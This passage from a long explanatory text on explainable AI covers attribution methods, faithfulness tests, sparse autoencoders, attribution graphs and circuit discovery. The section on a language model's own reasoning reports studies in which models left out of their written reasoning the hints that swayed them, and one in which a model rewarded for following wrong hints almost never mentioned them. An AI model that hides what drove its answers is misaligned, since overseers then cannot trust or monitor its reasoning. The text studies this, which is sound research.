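where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. In these methods, a "feature" is simply a part of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age, and not a property that the network represents internally. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features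 in $S$ come before $i$.

A network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other examples and averages the outputs. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Exact values therefore take too much computation for most networks, so programs estimate them from a sample of the subsets.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores and a constant base value add up to the output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces its usual ones. The proof helped give SHAP its reputation as the principled choice, but none of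 the three properties guarantees that the scores will answer a user's question.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose two scan classifiers take the same two inputs: whether a patch is bright and whether its edge is ragged, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The AND classifier reports a tumour only if both are true. The OR classifier reports one if either is true. A patient's patch is bright and ragged, so its input is (1, 1) and both classifiers output 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley value for brightness is

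$$\text{AND:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[f(1,1)-f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

$$\text{OR:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[f(1,1)-f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.5$$

Raggedness also gets 0.5 in both cases, so the two explanations are identical. But if a sharper scan showed that the edge was smooth, the AND classifier would no longer give the tumour label, while the OR classifier still would. A patient who wanted to contest the label would need to know whether a smooth edge would change it.

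The other methods can be compared on the same example by writing AND as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which have gradients.

| For each feature at (1, 1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if that feature alone becomes 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four possible inputs weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, almost no weight on (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
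| Gradient | 1 | 0 |

The gradient and the narrow version of LIME give different scores for the two classifiers. But for OR they give both features a score of zero, even though removing both would drop the output to 0. LIME's scores also depend on a width that the user has to choose.

Every method that gives one score per feature has this difficulty, because such scores cannot record how features act together. With two features, adding the number $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$ would be enough. It is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. With 20 yes-or-no features, a full account can need over a million such numbers. The size and nonlinearity that together make a network opaque therefore also make its attributions incomplete. One partial remedy is to score groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group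 of correlated features, and that group scores can avoid this failure.

### Counterfactuals and training examples

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. To find one, a program searches for the input closest to the original that gets a different label. Suppose the toy network's users call a patch suspicious if its score is above 0.36. The patch with brightness 1 and raggedness 0.5 scores 0.4. They would not have called it suspicious if its raggedness had been 0.3, or if its brightness had been 0.86.

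Both statements are exactly true of the network, and anyone can check them by running it again, which is an advantage over attributions. But it is easy to generalize too far from them. Smoother edges are not always safer, for example, because below a raggedness of about 0.23 the second hidden unit pushes the score back above 0.36. With images, the closest image with a different label often differs from the original only by changes too small to see, so engineers have to restrict the search to changes that mean something to people.

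*Training-data attribution* explains an output by identifying the training examples that influenced it. The direct method is to retrain the network without one example and see how the output changes. For example, a model's single weight might start at 0 and move halfway towards each right answer, which is 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. If the model is trained on a tumour and then healthy tissue, the weight ends at 0.25. Without the tumour it would end at 0, so the tumour's influence is 0.25. If the healthy tissue comes first, the tumour's influence is 0.5.

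Retraining a large network for every example would take far too much computation, so programs usually estimate the effect from gradients. They count a training example as helpful if a small training step on it would also reduce the loss on the case in question. Søgaard considers such estimates generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. Even two networks that see the same data in the same order will have different influential examples if their random starting weights differ. A list of ten influential passages would also leave out nearly all of the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that a thousand people would need almost four years of eight-hour days to read that text.

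### Tests of saliency maps

People used to judge saliency maps by eye. If a map highlighted the bird in a picture, the network seemed to be responding to the bird. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until all the weights were random. A map that explains what a network has learned should change as those weights are replaced.

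The maps from plain gradients changed when layers of the network were randomised, and so did those from GradCAM, which computes gradients for a late layer instead of for the pixels. But Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several layers had random weights.

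In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the label no longer had anything to do with its shape. They point out that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", even if it doesn't show how the network chose that label.

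The verdict on Guided Backpropagation may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the random-weight test's results depend on the images. When a picture has a single object in the middle, a good map and an edge detector's map will look alike anyway. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and trained networks to label only one of them, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. This criticism doesn't undermine Adebayo and colleagues' finding that a map's plausibility is no evidence that it is faithful.

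### Why common attributions can fail

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general result about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear.

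A model with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1, so a slight increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second. The score depends on the whole difference from the baseline, while the user wants to know how small changes to the input would affect the output.

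The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Choose any example, any feature and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising and falling. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of reasonable size, it contains two models that respond in these two ways but get the same score, because they differ in the right way further off. For any rule that infers the response from the score, it follows that

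$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports no response when there is none. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. If the rule is a coin toss, the two probabilities add up to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether real training produces such unfavourable networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and picked 20 examples from each dataset. For each example, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded the output, and checked how well the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME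 did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The image result is limited to single pixels, which few people want to know about, and a map might still highlight the right region. The results for tables are more worrying because the columns hold facts that people do ask about, such as the details of a credit application.

They propose deciding what one wants to know, then running the network many times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real responses found. This calculation assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Without further knowledge of the network, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

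### Measuring faithfulness

Later work has tested attributions by intervening inside networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model, then changed those features artificially and measured the effects. The size of a feature's score only weakly predicted the size of its effect, with a correlation of about 0.26 in a linear version of the experiment and 0.28 in a version with a neural network. The scores did not reliably predict whether an effect would be positive or negative. In the linear version, the model's plain weights predicted this far better, with a correlation of 0.41.

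Results like these depend on which measure of faithfulness researchers use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three. *Infidelity* measures how badly an explanation's scores predict the change in output when the input changes. *Sufficiency* measures how far the output falls when only the features marked as important are kept, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far it falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

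The AND and OR classifiers show how such conflicts arise when the explanation is "because the patch is bright". For OR, brightness alone keeps the output at 1, which is a perfect result for sufficiency. But removing brightness also leaves the output at 1, which is the worst result for comprehensiveness. For AND, both results are reversed. Both measures are reasonable, since "because" can mean that brightness was enough or that it was necessary.

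Some measures also favour certain methods by design. One common check is whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass it trivially, since their scores add up by construction. Tests that remove features can also mislead, because a network that has never seen a scan with grey patches may respond to the greyness itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the network's training covered such changes. Gradients fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes, and removal methods fail it because they use unfamiliar inputs. Training a network on partly hidden inputs would help with removal methods, but it has to happen before anyone asks for an explanation.

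Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between the measures should depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. One bank has proposed to choose these reasons with a variant of the Shapley value, and they find that the setting justifies some of the procedure's design choices but leaves others open. The choice of measure matters to applicants. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a low income or high debts. An applicant with both would receive two equally weighted reasons, but could pay off the debts and still be refused because of the low income.

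### Can a simplified explanation still help?

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book, which implies a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. Research has found that summaries that reword and condense their source more freely contain more sentences the source does not support. Søgaard regards saliency maps as an extreme case, since they replace a network with a linear model that has one number per input.

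Sarkar expects this trade-off to get worse. People can take in only so much information, so the length of a useful explanation is more or less fixed, and it must leave out more as models grow. This argument is strong for explanations of everything behind an output, but weaker for narrow questions. An engineer can find out whether a scan would keep its tumour label if the edge were smooth by running the network twice, no matter how many parameters it has.

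In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends simplified explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Critics argue that a method such as LIME cannot explain a network because it builds a second model, which works quite differently and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that science relies on idealised models, which misrepresent their subjects on purpose and still provide understanding. For example, a physicist who ignores friction can explain why a ball speeds up as it rolls down a slope.

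The comparison with science answers the objection that an explanation must copy the network to be useful, but it is less help to a user judging a particular explanation. The physicist knows that friction is missing and roughly when it matters, whereas someone who reads two scores of 0.5 can't tell what is missing without also knowing how the features interact. The comparison works best when an explanation comes with a measure of its error and a clear statement of which changes it covers.

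Some evidence suggests that even imperfect explanations improve decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

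Other experiments that Hatherley and colleagues discuss are less encouraging. In one, people reported about as much trust when given "placebic" explanations, which contain no information about the reason for an output, as when given real ones. In another, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. The maps may have helped the radiologists because they could compare each map with an image they knew how to read. A loan applicant has no similar way to check the bank's reasons.

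### A language model's own reasoning

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The model generates both kinds of explanation word by word, as it does all its text, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that they describe the computation behind the answer. A model may add two numbers by one method and describe another, just as people sometimes misreport the causes of their own judgements.

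Reasoning that comes before the answer has an advantage over an explanation that comes afterwards because it can help produce the answer. Each new word depends on the words already written. Researchers can check whether the reasoning affects the answer by deleting or altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. But reasoning that affects the answer can still omit other factors that affected it.

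To look for such omissions, experimenters ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C when the note is there, the note probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the note. When researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model with rewards for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it hardly ever mentioned them.

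Newer models have replaced both of these, and the figures may not apply to them. The method also detects only the influences that experimenters thought to plant. Still, the results show that a model's written reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

A model's written reasoning can still help developers monitor it for unwanted behaviour, even when the reasoning leaves out part of the computation, as long as the text shows signs of that behaviour.

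## What can be recovered by examining a network's internal parts?

A language model computes its answer from its activations, so they include whatever decided the answer, even if the model's written reasoning leaves it out. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study these activations and the weights that produce them, looking for parts of a trained network that do identifiable jobs and for the ways those parts combine.

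Biologists have long explained how a heart pumps blood by naming its chambers and valves, saying what each does, and showing how their arrangement moves the blood along. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the philosophical theory of such explanations to neural networks. The strategy has three steps, the last of them optional. *Decomposition* divides a system into parts and its behaviour into smaller tasks, *localisation* matches the tasks to the parts, and *recomposition* puts the results together in a working model. Rabiza's example is a project by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. They set out to state the algorithm these neurons follow and then build it by hand into a new network. This is a demanding test of their account, since a wrong one would probably produce a curve detector that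 doesn't work.

The approach depends on finding the right parts. Rabiza notes that single neurons are often poor candidates. One reason is superposition, in which features share neurons. A more serious possibility is Marr's worst case, in which the processes in a large network interact so much that it has no suitable parts. Whether this is so depends on what researchers find, and philosophical argument can't settle it.

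### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights $w$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone. An engineer who suspects that a tumour classifier registers which scanner took each image could record its activations for scans from two machines, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the layer carries information about the scanner.

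Recovering information from a network's activations with a linear readout does not show that the network uses it. The toy network that scores scan patches has two hidden activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes its score as $0.5h_1 + 0.9h_2$. Suppose radiologists care about a texture index equal to $0.44x_1 + 0.76x_2$, where $x_1$ is brightness and $x_2$ is raggedness. Whenever both hidden units are active, this index equals $0.9h_1 - 0.5h_2$, so a linear readout can recover it exactly. Yet if someone adds 0.9 to $h_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $h_2$, the index read from the activations rises by 1.06 while the score changes by $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$.

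A powerful probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. A second deep network could find tumours in the raw pixels, so its success would not show that the first network had detected them. Researchers usually keep probes linear for this reason.

### Interventions

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations during a run and see what happens to the output. They can set an activation to zero (*ablation*), push the activations along a chosen direction (*steering*), or copy in a value from a run on a different input (*patching*).

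Patching can expose effects that cancel out in the output. In the toy network, an input with brightness 1 and raggedness 0.5 gives hidden activations of 0.8 and 0 and a score of 0.4. Lowering the raggedness to 0.1 changes the activations to 0.64 and 0.12, but the score rises only to 0.428. Copying only the second activation from the smoother input's run into the first run raises the score to 0.508, while copying only the first activation lowers it to 0.32. The smoother edge therefore has two opposite effects, which someone who saw only the outputs would miss.

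In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) altered internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that identifying the state is a step that affects the answer, although they also found a direct shortcut from Dallas operating alongside it.

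Interventions can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. In the toy network, for example, no input patch can produce activations of 0.8 and 0.12 together if brightness cannot exceed 1. In a large network, an artificial state may activate a normally dormant pathway, which researchers may mistake for the usual mechanism. Some researchers reply that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the output. That is a fair answer for an engineer who wants to change the model's behavior, but less so for someone who wants to know how the model works without intervention.

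### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and most interventions require a guess about what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without one. It is a separate small network that takes in the activations $x$ of one layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ is a constant. The numbers $z_j$, which researchers often call latents, show how strongly each direction is present. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

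$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many latents can be active.

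The network with three features and two neurons shows what the penalty is for. Its three feature directions are evenly spaced, so they add up to zero. When features 1 and 2 are active, the two neurons have activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder that has learned these three directions could rebuild that point with latents of 1, 1 and 0. It could also use 2, 2 and 1, because adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. The first option has a penalty of $2\lambda$ and the second has $5\lambda$, so the penalty favours the correct answer. (The part that computes the latents usually has only one layer, so it may only approximate the best choice.)

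The same penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning a single direction for the pair. One latent along $(0.5, 0.87)$ reconstructs the point with a penalty of $\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. The latent is sparse and reconstructs the activations well, but it doesn't match any single feature in the network.

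An autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of latents or more, so people rarely label them by hand. Researchers collect passages in which a latent is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description with another prompt, for example by asking a model to use it to pick out the words on which the latent is active. The accuracy of these answers is the latent's *automatic interpretability* score.

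### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a network computes one feature from another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that an autoencoder's features usually combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the connections between features hard to follow. They proposed *transcoders*, which imitate what a group of neurons does to its input instead of rebuilding the activations at one point.

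Most language models are *transformers*, which split text into words or pieces of words called tokens. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders to replace the ordinary neurons in all layers at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. A model that runs on these features instead of the original neurons is called a replacement model, and it is only a rough copy. On prompts where an 18-layer research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, the best replacement chose the same token about half the time.

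To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections. They insert "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the original's, and they fix the attention layers' choices of where to look at whatever the original model did. The output now matches exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

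Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The sum of these contributions determines whether the target feature becomes active.

The result is an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential nodes, typically leaving a tenth of the total while losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test its predictions by intervening in the original.

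### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "36+59=". The attribution graph shows that the model used a different method from the one people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1.

One path works out the rough size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. (The detailed graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

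The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Before its nonlinearity, a feature that reads the two numbers separately just adds up one contribution from each. Suppose such a feature had to respond to every sum of 5. Its totals $T$ for four pairs of numbers must satisfy

$$T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4)$$

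because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both positive, at least one total on the right must be positive as well. With a threshold at zero, the feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. The model needs an intermediate step to recognise sums in general, and the entries for particular pairs of endings provide it.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91. If the model had kept the tens digit and added the remaining last digit to itself, the first answer would be 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second would be 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. So the experiments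 support the separation of the two paths better than they support the details of how each one works.

Other research supports the general picture. Nikankin and colleagues had already concluded that language models add using a collection of rules of thumb about size and remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and reached a different description, in which separate calculations of remainders work together like the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as rough and precise versions of that method, but concede that theirs may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

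When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They computed a graph for this longer conversation and found the same groups of features behind the answer as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on text full of human explanations taught it what people say about sums but did not give it access to its own method.

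Addition features are also unusually easy to label, because the researchers could test each one on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when it responded. When they had only examples of text, they made many mistakes, such as labelling the feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for sums that end in 5. Researchers can't test a feature for something like a harmful request on every possible input, so many labels for such features are probably less exact than they look.

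### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose the published cases from these successes, and add that even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

The most important omission is attention. The method holds fixed which parts of the text the attention layers draw on, so it can't explain why they draw on those parts. When the researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, which is what a user would most want to know.

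The graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have "can't answer" features that are active unless features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model makes something up about a half-familiar person requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers can add such features to a graph only if they already suspect that those features matter.

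A third difficulty is error nodes, which influence other nodes even though nobody can say what they represent or where they came from. In one test, the model refused a misspelled, oddly capitalised request to write malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on attacks, because attackers favour strange inputs.

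A graph may also reach the right output through different steps from the original network. A transcoder feature in an early layer can write directly to every later layer, so it could supply in one step what the original network computes in two. The sparsity penalty would favor this shortcut because it uses fewer active features. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the transcoder model matches the original by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Experiments on the original model are therefore very important, and the swap from Texas to California is more convincing than any graph on its own.

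Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions of the method on the website Neuronpedia. Replication by other groups makes a simple mistake in the original work less likely, but it doesn't remove limits built into the method.

### Do sparse autoencoders find what the network learned?

Saliency maps looked convincing until researchers produced similar maps from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of several copies with random weights. As a control, they also gave the trained model random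 noise in place of each word. They sampled 100 latents from every autoencoder and had a language model describe and test them.

The control scored close to chance. But in many settings the random models' interpretability scores were similar to the trained model's, particularly at the larger sizes, and reconstruction quality was often similar too. A random network can't have learned anything about language, so a good score on these measures doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found learned features.

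A random network can have interpretable latents simply because its input still consists of words. The word "river" may produce a pattern of activations that a latent can pick out, and "active on the word river" would then be a correct label for that latent. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may be faithfully describing a simple computation. They also found a difference that the scores had missed. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against the autoencoders.

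Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline had random directions $d_j$ that never changed. In another, the weights that decide when each latent is active stayed random, apart from an adjustable threshold. A third could move its directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. The researchers trained each version on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They report these results for the baselines and the normal autoencoders:

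| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Defenders of autoencoders can point out that these "random" baselines aren't fully random. The first two still learn half of their weights. In the third, a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that began at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. The baselines may score well partly because they have found something real. Even so, researchers can't determine whether an unrestricted autoencoder has found the right directions by using a measure that barely separates it from a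 severely restricted one.

Testing whether autoencoders find the right directions requires a case where those directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with one latent per feature. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every input, recovered 43 per cent.

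When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while a closely related design recovered 3 out of 3,200. This is the paper's most hopeful result, since it proves that an autoencoder can solve the problem in principle. It is also worrying for practical work, because the failing designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which most people would have taken for a fairly good fit. The rare features those designs missed may be the ones that matter to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

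Sparse autoencoders have also performed poorly in some practical uses. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work in which autoencoders underperformed on downstream tasks, and Ameisen and colleagues mention poor results in classifying inputs and steering outputs. The case for autoencoders is strongest when a team doesn't know which property to look for. If it does, a linear probe is the obvious thing to try first.

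### One behaviour, many circuits

Researchers who look for a mechanism in a network usually assume there is only one to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every *circuit*, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted.

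They found 85 different circuits that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations such as AND or OR, giving 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

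One neuron can have several interpretations, each consistent with its activation in every case. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is on, 0.4 when only the second is on, 0.5 when only the first is on, and 1 when both are. If any activation above 0.2 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR. If the threshold is 0.75, it computes AND, and if it is 0.45, the neuron copies the first input.

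The neuron in this example has four different activations, so a label with only two values loses information. A stricter standard that required an explanation to account for all four activations would reject all three labels. Méloux and colleagues similarly propose that explanations should cover every state of the network and justify leaving any part out. Lenient standards therefore cause part of the problem, although nobody has shown that stricter ones would leave a single explanation.

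Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But when they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same neurons for an enormous number of tasks, which might leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

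Some researchers would accept many explanations as long as each one predicts and controls the output, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. That is enough for engineers who only need one reliable way to change an output, but it works less well in an accident investigation, where two explanations may trace the failure to different parts and lead to different repairs. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't single out one explanation by choosing the simplest circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging mechanistic explanations by a wider set of explanatory virtues, which is how scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data.

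### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even someone who wanted the simplest circuit might be unable to find it. A network with 30 removable parts has about a billion subsets, and one with 300 has about $2 \times 10^{90}$, though clever methods can sometimes avoid checking them all. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on how hard circuit discovery is computationally as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

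A simple construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a network whose first-layer units all output 1. Each unit in the second layer is an alarm that watches some of the first-layer units. It computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the units it watches})$$

which is 0 if at least one of them is left and 1 if an analyst has removed them all. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the alarms})$, so it stays at 1 only while every alarm is silent. The analyst now wants to keep as few first-layer units as possible without changing the output.

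Finding the smallest set of units is the same problem as staffing a clinic with the fewest interpreters who together speak all the patients' languages. The first-layer units correspond to the interpreters, and the alarms correspond to the languages. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem and have proved that it is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of interpreters grows, and most experts believe that none exists. A program that could quickly find the smallest set of units in any network could also quickly solve every set cover problem.

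This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some networks are hard. A network designed to encode a staffing problem may have little in common with one trained by gradient descent on scans or text. Trained networks might have a regular structure that makes the search easier. People routinely solve many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, because the cases that come up in practice are manageable or because a good answer is enough.

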